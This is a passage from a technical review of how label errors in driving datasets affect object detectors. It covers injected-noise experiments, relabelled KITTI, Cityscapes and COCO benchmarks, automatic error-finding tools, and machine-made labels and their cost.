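| Wrong classes, 50% of images | 0.385 | 0.342 | 0.456 |
| Combined box errors, 25% | 0.457 | 0.527 | 0.666 |
| Combined box errors, 50% | 0.317 | 0.368 | 0.605 |

Part of the advantage comes from choosing among more items. Suppose a batch holds eight images, 25% of all images are mislabelled, and the networks always discard exactly two. Some batches contain three or more mislabelled images, so even if the networks recognise every error, the mislabelled images they keep make up an average of 5.8% of the batch. With five objects per image, the networks discard ten of 40 objects. The number of mislabelled objects then varies proportionally less, and the average share kept falls to 2.7%.

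The score of 0.666 is higher than the 0.629 the detector reached with clean labels, but this does not mean that the errors helped. Chadwick and Newman note that wider measures did not show the same result. They give no score for co-teaching on clean labels, which might have been higher still. Co-teaching also needs an estimate of the error rate and enough memory for two networks.

Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching*, applied co-teaching to YOLOv5, trained on KITTI labels generated by a vision-language model. Per-object co-teaching raised mAP from 31.1 to 46.6, but the same detector reached 90.3 with human labels. The method can discard doubtful boxes but cannot add missing ones, and they attribute much of the gap to objects that the labelling model never found.

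Two other remedies deal with missing boxes directly. Soft sampling, by Wu and colleagues, reduces the weight of background regions that might hide an unlabelled object. A region that partly overlaps a labelled box is very likely to be a poor fit to that object, so its "background" label is trustworthy. A region far from any labelled box may contain something that the labellers overlooked. With o as a region's overlap (IoU) with the nearest labelled box, the weight is

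w(o) = 0.25 + 0.75 exp(−50 exp(−20 o))

Soft sampling gives a weight of 0.25 to a region that doesn't overlap a labelled object, 0.55 at an overlap of 0.2 and 0.91 at 0.3. Skipping every region on an unlabelled object would stop the detector from learning that the object is background, but the engineer would need to know where those objects are. With 30% of the boxes missing, soft sampling recovered about three fifths of the lost mAP, raising it to 78.2. With half missing, it recovered about four fifths, raising mAP to 73.5.

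At a deletion rate of 30%, ignoring distant regions altogether was worse than ordinary training because the detector saw too little true background. Soft sampling also helped on Open Images, a photo collection with naturally incomplete labels, where it raised mAP from 42.6 to 45.9.

The background recalibration loss of Zhang and colleagues reverses the correction for regions that look like objects and gives all doubtful regions a lower weight. With 65% of the boxes missing, it raised RetinaNet's mAP from 0.598 to 0.662. Most of the gain came from the lower weight, since the reversal raised mAP only to 0.608 when the doubtful regions kept their full weight. On complete labels, the loss lowered mAP by about 1.5 points, so it helps only if many boxes are missing.

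Voting among detectors helps against more kinds of error. Chan and colleagues combined their three detectors and kept only the detections that most of them agreed on. This raised the safety-weighted score by an average of 34% over the individual detectors, though Faster R-CNN alone did better on the simulated scenes. A car would need more memory and computing time to run all three detectors at once.

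A method designed for one kind of label error can fail when several kinds occur together. Chan and colleagues found that OA-MIL, which was designed for misplaced boxes, also handled wrong classes well, but not missing or extra boxes. When Ryoo and colleagues tested it on their mixture of label errors at 20%, it lowered AP from 26.6 to 24.7. SoftTeacher, a method for learning from partly labelled data, raised AP to 29.0.

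### Errors placed at random

All of these injection studies placed their errors at random. Ryoo and colleagues chose to do so because realistic errors would need a separate design for each dataset. Random errors make the results easier to compare, but they also favour the detector, since in theory they should average out. Lidar research also uses random errors. *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) tests networks that label every laser point, using uniform label noise in three driving datasets.

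*Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label* (2025) compares two ways of deleting 30% of the pedestrian boxes in KAIST, a set of street scenes recorded with both colour and thermal cameras. One method deletes boxes at random. The other is more likely to delete narrow boxes, which is more realistic because people are more likely to overlook small pedestrians. The miss rate (lower is better) was 13.0% after random deletion and 13.9% after selective deletion. In daytime scenes, the rates were 14.0% and 15.5%, while at night they were nearly the same.

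The difference is in the direction theory predicts, but small. It may understate the harm to distant pedestrians, since a single miss rate combines them with near ones that kept most of their labels. The corruption is also mild compared with real labels that leave out nearly all the people in a crowd or beyond a certain distance.

Injected position errors have the same limitation. They go in all directions and can average out, whereas the lidar timing errors described in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* mostly go in one direction within each dataset.

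Random errors may also make methods for dealing with label errors look better than they are. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) reports that an automatic correction method found over 90% of missing and invented boxes when 5% of the labels in four farming datasets were wrong, and that correcting these errors raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points. Penquitt and colleagues found that methods with good results on artificial errors performed poorly on real ones.

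Chadwick and Newman tested co-teaching on errors that were not random. They recorded drives with a wide-angle camera, a zoom camera and radar, and used an existing detector to label the images. Because the two cameras sat close together, they could copy the detector's labels for distant vehicles from the zoom images to the wide-angle ones. The labels still contained mistakes, such as a missing box for a car directly ahead. They trained on 17,553 frames and tested on 5,015 frames labelled in the same way, then on a small part of those 5,015 frames labelled by hand.

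| Training method | AP, automatic test labels | AP, hand-made test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.528 | 0.302 |
| Co-teaching by image | 0.517 | 0.321 |
| Co-teaching by object | 0.555 | 0.327 |

The ordinary detector scored 0.226 lower against the hand-made labels than against the automatic ones. Chadwick and Newman warn that the automatic test labels might share the biases of the training labels, which would raise the score of a detector that repeated them. They also explain that the person labelling the frames could see the zoom images and marked many tiny vehicles, which are hard for any detector to find. The gap therefore reflects both shared errors and a harder test.

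Co-teaching by object helped much less here than on KITTI. It raised AP by 0.025 on the hand-made labels, which is within the variation between runs. On KITTI, it raised AP by 0.21 and 0.29 for the combined errors injected at random. Co-teaching finds wrong labels by checking which ones disagree with what the network has learned. If the labelling detector always overlooks the same kind of vehicle, the network learns to overlook it too, and the missing labels no longer disagree with its predictions.

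## Retraining detectors on corrected labels

The most direct way to measure the harm from real errors is to relabel a dataset more carefully, train the same detector on the old labels and on the new ones, and compare the two. The old labels contain the mistakes people actually made, which follow patterns that random fault injection leaves out. The method's weakness is that the test set's labels may contain the same mistakes.

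### Pedestrians in Los Angeles

Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) ran an early experiment of this kind in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* They relabelled the standard training set (4,250 frames with about 1,600 pedestrian examples) and the 4,024 test frames of Caltech-USA, a dataset of 2.5 hours of video from a car driving through Los Angeles.

Experts marked pedestrians by hand as a benchmark for detectors. They easily beat every detector, except when a match required an IoU of 0.8 or more. This result revealed a problem with the original labels. The labellers had drawn boxes in only some frames, and software had filled in the rest by moving each box in a straight line. People bob up and down as they walk, so the boxes in most frames were slightly out of place.

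The new labellers drew a line from the top of each person's head to the point between the feet, and software turned the line into a box. They could watch the whole video to decide whether a shape was a person. They also marked crowds, posters and statues as regions to ignore in training and scoring. A detector trained on INRIA, a separate set of pedestrian photographs, allowed a neutral comparison of the old and new Caltech labels. Its correct detections had a median IoU of 0.84 with the new boxes and 0.76 with the old ones.

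The researchers also made a "pruned" set to separate the effect of position errors from that of other mistakes. They matched old boxes to new ones at an IoU of at least 0.5 and kept the old positions. They marked old boxes without a match as regions to ignore and added new boxes without a match. The pruned labels correct missing and spurious pedestrians but not misplaced boxes.

The researchers trained two detectors, ACF and the stronger RotatedFilters, on five sixths of the training frames and tested them on the rest. The table gives the miss rate, averaged over thresholds that allow between one false alarm per 100 images and one per image. A lower rate is better.

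| Detector | Training labels | Miss rate, original test labels | Miss rate, new test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | Original | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| ACF | Pruned | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| ACF | New | 41.3% | 34.3% |
| RotatedFilters | Original | 28.6% | 33.0% |
| RotatedFilters | Pruned | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| RotatedFilters | New | 31.7% | 25.7% |

On the new test labels, correcting missing and spurious boxes lowered the stronger detector's miss rate by 7.1 points, and better alignment lowered it by only another 0.2. On the original test labels, both detectors scored worse after training on the fully corrected set, because they now placed boxes where the old labels did not. Training on the pruned labels lowered the miss rate on both test sets.

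Alignment mattered more in an experiment with ten times as many training frames. The researchers trained a detector on the hand-corrected tenth of the frames and used it to shift the original boxes in the other nine tenths. Training on the resulting labels cut the miss rate on the new test labels from 17.2% to 13.0%. The miss rate was 14.5% when they trained the aligning detector on only half of the corrected frames and changed nothing in the original training labels except the box positions. Aligning the boxes with a detector trained on the original labels also helped, lowering the miss rate to 15.7%. Some of the misplacement was therefore random enough for a detector to average out, but removing more of it required correct labels.

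These gains may be larger than they would be with a modern detector. Both detectors were boosted decision forests, in which each new tree gives more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong, including the mislabelled ones. The dataset was also small by current standards. The advantage remained even when a neural network trained on the original labels rescored the detections. The miss rate was then 10.0% for the detector trained on corrected labels and 13.8% for the one trained on the originals.

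### Relabelling KITTI and Cityscapes

In September 2026, Penquitt and colleagues published a similar test with modern neural networks. They split the relabelling into small tasks. First, three annotators in turn marked every object of a given class with a point, including doubtful ones, each adding what the previous ones had missed. One annotator then drew a tight box around each marked object, and a second checked it. Next, at least 11 annotators voted on the class of each object or chose "can't solve", with doubtful objects receiving up to 44 votes. Experts looked for remaining omissions and merged duplicate boxes.

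Correcting labels this way is slow. Based on the recorded times, each KITTI image takes about six minutes, even if every object needs only 11 votes. The full project, which also covered COCO and PASCAL VOC, took 5,000 hours. For the Cityscapes training images, the team saved time by keeping the original boxes and asking annotators only to add missing objects.

The new labels cover 60% more objects than the originals in KITTI (63,348, up from 39,597) and 5% more in Cityscapes (65,856, up from 62,649). Experts searched a sample of images for objects that either set of labels had missed. In KITTI, the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects and the new ones missed 11.6%. In Cityscapes, the original labels missed 11.1% and the new ones 3.8%. However, the new labels are no more accurate about what class an object belongs to. About 3.5% of the classes in KITTI were clearly wrong in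 both versions.

Missing boxes were the main error, but their number depends heavily on what counts as one. The team published a loose count, which includes objects of any size whose class won at least half of the votes, and a strict count, which includes only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class won at least 80%.

| Missing boxes in KITTI | Whole image | Outside "don't care" regions |
|---|---|---|
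| Loose count | 22,710 (57% of original boxes) | 6,650 (17%) |
| Strict count | 961 (2.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

The KITTI benchmark ignores detections in its unlabelled "don't care" regions, so missing labels there can affect training but not a detector's official score.

The strict count leaves out objects that matter to a moving car. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 30 metres. The strict count excludes pedestrians farther away than that.

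### Old and new test labels

Penquitt and colleagues first tested detectors trained on the original labels against both the original and the new test labels. For comparison, they included Grounding DINO, a large model that finds objects from a text description, without training it on either driving dataset. The scores below are AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The new test labels include only objects whose class won at least 80% of the votes.

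| Detector | KITTI, original | KITTI, new | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

All three detectors trained on KITTI lost more than half of their score, and Grounding DINO moved from last place to first. This change in order was an exception to the stable rankings that Penquitt and colleagues reported overall. They concluded that the trained detectors had overfitted to the original labels and did not generalise well to the task.

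Missing labels cannot explain the whole drop. RT-DETR's AP on large objects fell from 80.2 to 44.4, although labellers seldom miss large objects. Grounding DINO's rose from 36.2 to 67.5. A likelier cause is that the two teams drew boxes differently. KITTI came without explicit labelling rules, so Penquitt and colleagues wrote their own. The University of Warwick audit had found KITTI boxes that enclose the full extent of partly hidden vehicles, whereas the new annotators drew tight boxes. A detector that learned the old convention would score lower on the new labels without being any less safe on the road. The fall from 78.5 to 27.3 therefore overstates the harm from label errors.

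### What retraining changed

The team then trained three detectors on the new labels and compared them with versions trained on the original ones. The table gives the change in AP, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Detector | Change on original test labels | Change on new test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Cityscapes | RT-DETR | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| Cityscapes | YOLOv8 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
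| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | −36.3 | +28.6 |
| KITTI | RT-DETR | −44.0 | +34.1 |
| KITTI | YOLOv8 | −43.4 | +27.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | −2.7 | +0.3 |
| PASCAL VOC | RT-DETR | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| PASCAL VOC | YOLOv8 | −2.2 | +0.9 |

The Cityscapes result is the easiest to interpret, because the annotators only added boxes. The original training labels lacked about 4,000 objects, or 7.6% of their total, and adding them raised AP on the new test labels by an average of 1.0 point. Judging by the random deletions by Ryoo and colleagues, a similar share of missing boxes would lower AP by about 0.5 points, a little less than this gain. Both figures are small, and the paper gives a single result for each combination, so some of the differences may be due to chance. On the original test labels, the average change was close to zero.

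Nearly half of the net increase in Cityscapes training boxes came from bicycles, which rose from 3,729 to 5,180. If bicycles alone had gained 8 points of AP, the average over the eight classes would have risen by only 1 point. The original labels had included some of the added bicycles, but only as part of a "bicycle group" region.

The KITTI result is much harder to interpret. Training on the new labels raised scores by about 30 points on one test set and lowered them by about 40 on the other. Each detector did far better on test labels made the same way as its training labels, and the scores alone don't show which set of labels is closer to the truth.

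The team also tried training on the share of votes for each class instead of the winning class. RT-DETR's scores then matched its real accuracy more closely, which would make it easier to choose an operating threshold. The results for YOLOv8 were mixed.

### Test labels that share the training errors

A detector can score higher on a test set by repeating the mistakes in its training labels if the test labels contain the same mistakes. Suppose that labellers consistently leave out distant cyclists in both the training and the test images, so that only 70 of the 100 cyclists in the test images are labelled. Detector A, trained on these labels, finds 65 of the 70 labelled cyclists and none of the distant ones. Detector B, trained on corrected labels, finds the same 65 and also 20 of the distant ones. Neither reports anything that is not a cyclist.

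| Detector | Precision, original labels | Recall, original labels | Precision, corrected labels | Recall, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

A looks better on the original labels because they leave out 20 distant cyclists that B finds, and the test counts those detections as false alarms. A actually misses 35 cyclists and B misses 15, so a company that chose its detector by the original score would deploy the worse one. A larger test set would not help, because labellers would leave out the same kind of cyclist in the new images.

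Test labels that contain the same kind of error as the training labels can also favour large networks over small ones. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) cites *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller) for the finding that larger models are more likely to memorise noisy labels and then make worse predictions. Some of those predictions would match the faulty test labels and be scored as correct.

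Correcting the test labels removes this bias but can introduce another. If the same people correct both the training and the test images, a detector trained on their labels also learns their habits, such as how tightly they draw a box. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that an independent comparison would need a third set of labels or a different task.

They offer Grounding DINO's results as indirect evidence, because the model had not been trained on either version of the driving labels. Its higher scores on the new labels for KITTI and Cityscapes suggest that these labels match the images more closely. The INRIA detector served the same purpose in the Caltech study. This kind of evidence can show which labels are better, but not how much a detector gains from training on them.

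### Corrected labels for everyday photographs

COCO has enough competing sets of labels for a fairer test. In *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025) automatically corrected its training labels to produce MJ-COCO. They ran a detector on six versions of each suspect image, some flipped and some rescaled, and kept objects found in at least four. They then merged overlapping boxes, checked doubtful ones with a separate image classifier and adjusted some positions. The number of labelled people rose from 262,465 to 435,252.

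They trained five detectors on each version and tested them on four sets of labels. COCO's test labels come from the same labelling effort as the original training labels. Sama-COCO is a manual relabelling of COCO images. Objects365 and PASCAL VOC have different images and labellers. The table gives the change in AP, in percentage points, after switching to the corrected training labels.

| Detector | COCO | Sama-COCO | Objects365 | PASCAL VOC |
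|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | −1.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| YOLOv3 | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| YOLOX | −2.0 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | −0.6 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Libra R-CNN | −0.5 | +1.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

All five detectors did worse on COCO's own labels and better on Sama-COCO and Objects365. A researcher with only the original test set would have concluded that the corrections did harm. The gains on Sama-COCO and Objects365 averaged about 1 point, similar to the Cityscapes result, and results on PASCAL VOC showed no consistent change.

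The Objects365 test is not fully independent, because Kim and colleagues used examples from Objects365 and PASCAL VOC when they built their correction method. The corrected labels may therefore follow some of those datasets' conventions. Sama-COCO avoids this problem, but its images come from COCO.

Kim and colleagues also report that in an earlier study by Ma, Ushiku and Sagara (2022), trained annotators relabelled part of COCO under detailed guidelines, and the new labels tended to lower mAP. Such a drop is not good evidence that careful labelling harms a detector, because in the MJ-COCO experiment, whether the score rose or fell depended on whose labels the researchers used for testing.

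### Finding real errors automatically

Because full relabelling is slow, several research groups have built tools that, like Fixy, pick out suspicious labels for a person to check. The simplest approach is to review every prediction that matches no label. On KITTI, this found nearly all the errors that Penquitt and colleagues had identified by relabelling, but only about one in 56 suggestions was a real error.

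Better tools rank their suggestions so that a reviewer can stop early. The table shows how well four of them found the real label errors in KITTI, each at the setting that best balanced precision and recall.

| How the tool ranks suggestions | Share that were real errors | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| By the detector's confidence | 57% | 62% |
| By confidence and an estimate of the whole image's label quality (ObjectLab) | 41% | 34% |
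| By a second model's estimate that the prediction is correct (MetaDetect) | 51% | 16% |
| By the training loss for each object (loss inspection) | 21% | 25% |

The three more elaborate tools all did worse than ranking by confidence, although some had done well on simulated errors. The order changed with the definition of an error. When only large, clear errors counted, MetaDetect did best, as 36% of its suggestions were correct and it found 48% of the errors.

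*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* shows that results on simulated label errors can be far from results on real ones. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues deleted some labels, changed the classes of others and added spurious ones, then trained a network to find these changes from the image, the altered labels and another model's prediction. They tested it on Cityscapes labels that outline objects pixel by pixel.

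| Errors in Cityscapes | Number | Found | False alarms | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 3,106 | 2,975 (96%) | 4,423 | 61.7 |
| Real | 459 | 323 (70%) | 4,568 | 5.5 |

Much of this gap arises because the simulated test contained nearly seven times as many errors, while the network raised almost the same number of false alarms in both tests. As a result, 40% of its suggestions were correct in the simulated test and under 7% in the other. A tool tested on data in which a fifth of the labels are wrong will look much more efficient than it would on a dataset with few errors.

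The lower share of errors found, 70% instead of 96%, suggests that real errors are also harder to recognise. Even 70% may be too high. The researchers compiled the list of 459 by checking suggestions from this network and one earlier tool, so it leaves out any error that both missed. However, they say the list is only a selection, so some of the false alarms may be real errors that nobody had confirmed.

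Kim and colleagues instead recorded the loss and gradient size for each image while a detector trained on COCO, and flagged images with unusual values. A human expert had found at least one label error in about 35% of the 117,000 images. The tool flagged 72% of these, and the expert had found errors in 71% of the images it flagged. The paper's figure of 44.9% faulty images is too high because it includes 11,776 correctly labelled images that the tool flagged by mistake.

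A reviewer still has to check a flagged image for errors, and may find none, because a high loss can also mean that the image is difficult. Distant, half-hidden cyclists, for example, are hard to detect even with correct labels. A company that deleted every high-loss example without checking it could lose the rare and difficult cases its detector most needs.

The choice of detector also matters. The KITTI figures for ranking by confidence come from Grounding DINO's predictions. Both figures were about half as high with Cascade R-CNN, which Penquitt and colleagues had trained separately for each dataset. Even with almost no minimum score, Cascade R-CNN proposed only 62% of the missing or faulty objects, while Grounding DINO proposed nearly all of them. Cascade R-CNN may be weaker in general, but training on KITTI's labels also teaches a detector to ignore the objects that the labellers left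 out. On Cityscapes, where the original labels were much more complete, the two detectors did about equally well.

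## Machine-made labels and the trade of quality for quantity

Models that label driving data can miss objects just as people do, but developers use them because they are cheap. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) estimated that people would need about 2,500 hours to label the 70,000 training images of Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), a driving dataset with 1.29 million labelled objects, and that a commercial service would charge about $46,000. A model that finds objects from text descriptions labelled the images in 19 minutes on one graphics processor, for 29 cents. Several of the researchers work at Voxel51, which sells software for managing image data, and their estimate leaves out the cost of checking the results.

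### How a machine labels a drive

Labelling happens after the drive, so the labelling model can be too large and slow to run in a car. Bhaskar and colleagues used OWLv2, a vision-language model that took 39 milliseconds per image on their hardware. YOLOv5, the detector they trained on its labels, took 13 milliseconds.

An offline model can also use images from later in the drive. Tesla's patent US12807177B2, granted on 24 November 2026, claims a system that uses labels from later camera images to fill in or correct an uncertain value in earlier ones. For example, a vehicle 150 metres ahead may cover too few pixels for a reliable distance estimate. Once the recording car is closer, the system can measure the vehicle's position and work out where it was in the earlier images.

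An earlier Tesla patent, *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements* (Elluswamy, Bauch and colleagues, 2021), describes how to derive the label for one moment from a series of recordings. A US patent examiner's summary of the method, published by Prosecution Insights, gives the example of a lane line. The system can precisely locate the section near the car, but a bend or hill may hide the far section, so it uses a later frame for that part. The patents don't show how accurate the labels are or whether Tesla uses these methods.

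Labels can also come from extra sensors. A third Tesla patent, *Estimating object properties using visual image data* (Musk, Elluswamy and Sahai, 2022), describes training a model to estimate distance from camera images, using a distance sensor to supply the correct answers. In *Technically Speaking* (2021), the driverless-car company Motional also describes an offline system that labels training data for its next vehicles.

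Other systems combine several models. Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection*, labelled lidar recordings from a sensor-equipped bicycle in Munich. They ran detectors trained on Waymo, nuScenes and Lyft data over the recordings, merged boxes that clustered in the same place, and linked the results across frames into tracks. This gave them 16,345 boxes in 941 frames without manual correction.

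### What the labelling model misses

Machine-made errors tend to follow patterns because the same model labels every frame. A model that cannot recognise cyclists at 80 metres will leave most of them unlabelled at that distance, and the car's detector will learn to treat them as background. Later frames help only if they show the cyclist more clearly. A cyclist who turns off the road before the recording car gets close may have no label in any frame.

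Movement also causes errors. Working backwards suits lane lines, which do not move, but for a moving vehicle the system also has to estimate the path between two frames. A simple estimate can be wrong if the vehicle brakes or turns, much as straight-line interpolation displaced the pedestrian boxes in Caltech-USA.

Sensor range also limits machine-made labels. NVIDIA, which makes computers for self-driving cars, points out that detecting vehicles at 200 metres instead of 100 gives a car travelling at 70 miles per hour much more time to react. The gain is about three seconds. But lidar returns become sparse with distance, so a labelling system that relies on lidar produces the fewest labels at the distances where a long-range camera detector needs them most.

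Combining models removes errors only if the models make different ones. If three detectors each miss 20% of cyclists independently, all three miss the same cyclist less than 1% of the time. If they all trained on data with few cyclists, their misses overlap, and all three could still miss the same cyclist close to 20% of the time. Finkbeiner and colleagues report that cyclists make up under 1% of nuScenes labels. Their combined machine labels had an AP of 79.6 for vehicles, 60.2 for cyclists and 51.7 for pedestrians when measured against human-checked labels.

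Developers also choose how confident the model must be before its box becomes a label. A high threshold gives accurate boxes but leaves out objects that are hard for the model to detect. Griffin and colleagues measured this trade-off with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, using human labels as the reference. One model's F1 score on PASCAL VOC was 0.759 at a threshold of 0.5 but 0.034 at 0.9. Their best results came at thresholds averaging 0.33, and they warned against high ones. The corruption experiments support this advice, since missing boxes usually did more harm than invented ones.

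On BDD, the best set of machine labels reached an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.785 on PASCAL VOC. If precision and recall were equal, the machine would get about half of its boxes wrong and miss about half of the human-labelled objects. Griffin and colleagues attribute the low score to driving images being unlike the photographs the labelling models were trained on.

### Detectors trained on machine-made labels

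Bhaskar and colleagues trained YOLOv5 from scratch on OWLv2's labels and compared it with the same detector trained on human labels. They used KITTI, BDD100K (the same driving dataset as BDD) and ACDC, a set of street scenes in conditions such as fog and rain. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | OWLv2 itself | YOLOv5, machine labels | YOLOv5, machine labels with co-teaching | YOLOv5, human labels |
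|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 32.3 | 31.1 | 46.6 | 90.3 |
| BDD100K | 30.8 | 32.1 | 43.2 | 51.9 |
| ACDC | 18.8 | 20.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 |

With ordinary training, the detector scored within 1.3 points of the model that had labelled its data. Co-teaching, in which two networks discard doubtful boxes for each other, raised the scores by 7 to 16 points. They were still below the scores obtained with human labels, by 43.7 points on KITTI, 8.7 on BDD100K and 2.3 on ACDC.

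Even the detector trained on human labels did poorly on ACDC, which leaves little room for a gap. OWLv2 had its lowest score there, so its labels were probably not especially good. The researchers, however, see the small gap as a sign that their method works well in difficult conditions.

The KITTI gap may overstate the harm, because a detector trained on KITTI's own labels also learns its labellers' style of drawing boxes, which the test labels share. *MonoSOWA* (2025), a method for training 3D detectors without human labels, reports a similar problem on the related KITTI-360 dataset, where human-drawn boxes include the hidden parts of objects.

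The Munich bicycle study is the clearest case of detectors outperforming their labels. Finkbeiner and colleagues took four lidar detectors pretrained on nuScenes and fine-tuned them on the 941 machine-labelled frames. They then tested the detectors on 86 frames with 1,854 human-checked boxes, counting a detection as correct if its centre was close enough to that of a labelled box.

| Detector | mAP before | mAP after | Cyclist AP before | Cyclist AP after |
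|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 48.4 | 71.8 | 48.9 | 74.4 |
| SECOND | 56.6 | 74.2 | 47.0 | 73.5 |
| TransFusion-L | 62.3 | 77.1 | 58.4 | 77.7 |
| VoxelNeXt | 63.5 | 77.2 | 59.5 | 77.7 |

The machine labels had an mAP of 63.9, and every detector scored at least 7.9 points higher than its labels. At a fixed score threshold of 0.3, each detector also found more of the real objects in all three classes than its labels included.

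A possible explanation comes from the theory of missing labels. Suppose that the labels include 60% of cyclists and no false ones. Scored as detections, these labels cannot have an AP above 60, because the other 40% of cyclists have no box. A detector trained on them learns to give a typical cyclist a score of about 0.6 and background a score of about zero, so it can rank every cyclist above the background and reach an AP close to 100. This works only if the unlabelled cyclists look like the labelled ones. If the unlabelled 40% were the most distant cyclists, the detector would learn to ignore distant cyclists.

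Several features of the test favour the machine labels. The human annotator corrected the machine's boxes, so the test may also lack some objects that the machine missed. The 365 cyclist boxes come from three 15-second sequences and probably show only a few different people. The test covers only objects within 40 metres, and the detectors had already learned from nuScenes's human labels. Finkbeiner and colleagues did not train on human labels from Munich, so the result does not show how much better those would have been.

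### Refining misplaced boxes

Machine labels can also misplace boxes, and a second network can correct some of these errors. Bär, Uhrig and colleagues (2023) tested this on PASCAL VOC in *A Novel Benchmark for Refinement of Noisy Localization Labels in Autolabeled Datasets*. They simulated machine errors by randomly moving the edges of each box, by up to 25% of its width or height at the highest noise level. A refinement network then received each image with its noisy boxes and predicted better ones.

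Training on the noisy boxes lowered a detector's score at every IoU threshold, and most at thresholds of 0.7 and above. At the highest noise level, refinement raised the average overlap between the noisy and true boxes by 13.9 percentage points. A detector trained on the refined boxes gained up to 34.2 points of mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.8. But refinement did not improve boxes whose edges had moved by less than about 10% of the box's size, and refining correct labels slightly lowered the detector's score.

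These gains are probably larger than a developer would see in practice. The refinement network trained on the correct boxes for the same images whose noisy boxes it later repaired, and a company that relies on machine labels would not have the correct boxes. The simulation also assumed that the labelling model had found every object and that its position errors were random.

### Adding human labels

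A small share of human labels can recover much of the loss. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced some of the machine labels in KITTI's training set with human ones.

| Share of human labels | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 46.6 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 77.8 |

They attribute the improvement mainly to objects that OWLv2 had failed to label. Some of the gain may also come from learning KITTI's way of drawing boxes.

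A separate test used only machine labels and increased the number of images. Going from 60% to 100% of the training set, or from about 3,600 to 6,000 images, raised mAP from 38.3 to 46.6. The last 600 images still added about 2 points, so the gains from more images had not yet reached a limit. Replacing machine labels with human ones on about 1,500 images raised mAP by 31.2 points, about six times the gain per image from adding machine-labelled images.

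Machine labels can also be useful for pretraining a detector before training it on human labels. On the Waymo Open Dataset, *MonoSOWA* reports that a detector pretrained on machine labels and then trained on 25% of the human labels outperformed one trained from scratch on all the human labels. The pretrained detector's advantage grew with more human labels.

### What a fixed budget buys

If errors are random, an error rate of ε in theory multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)². Cheap labels are therefore the better purchase when a careful label costs more than that many cheap ones. The break-even price of a careful label is 1.6 times that of a cheap one at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

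Griffin and colleagues estimate that human labels cost about 160,000 times as much as machine labels. At that ratio, machine labels would be better value even if 49% of them were wrong, provided that the errors were random and the developer had enough images. The calculation excludes the costs of recording the images and training on them. Systematic errors remain however many labels a company buys, so cheaper labels cannot make up for them.

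*On the Importance of Label Quality for Semantic Segmentation* (Zlateski, Jaroensri and colleagues, 2018) compared rough and precise outlines of objects in street scenes as training labels for networks that assign a class to every pixel. A larger set of rough labels could match a smaller set of precise ones, and performance depended mostly on the total time spent on labelling. Training on rough labels first and then on a few precise ones worked as well as, or better than, training on many precise labels, and took a fraction of the labelling time.

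In *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation*, Das and colleagues (2023) used machine-made labels to fill the areas that annotators had left blank. On Cityscapes and BDD100K, models trained this way performed close to those trained on full annotation, for a small part of the annotation budget.

These results do not carry over directly to object detection. Rough outlines cause errors mainly along object edges, where the errors may fall on either side and partly cancel. The labels used by Das and colleagues also show which areas are unlabelled, so the method can treat those areas as unknown. In a detection dataset, a missing box looks the same as real background.

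Kognic, a company that sells labelling for driving data, tested the trade-off between label quality and quantity for detectors in *Why Superior Annotations Are Critical for Safer Autonomous Vehicles*. Its trained annotators and a second professional workforce, which had no training in Kognic's guidelines, labelled the same 3,000 road images. The first group drew 55,930 boxes and the second drew 44,311. In one highway scene, the second group left out an entire car park, which accounted for most of the 91-object difference between the two sets of labels.

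Kognic trained the same detector on each set and tested both versions on new images labelled to its own standard. The detector trained on the first set scored an AP of 40.0, and the one trained on the second scored 37.9. The second also predicted 14% fewer objects, especially small ones. Ryoo and colleagues found that deleting 20% of the boxes in COCO at random lowered AP by 1.3 points. Kognic's larger drop of 2.1 points fits the idea that patterned omissions do more harm than random ones, although the datasets differ in many ways.

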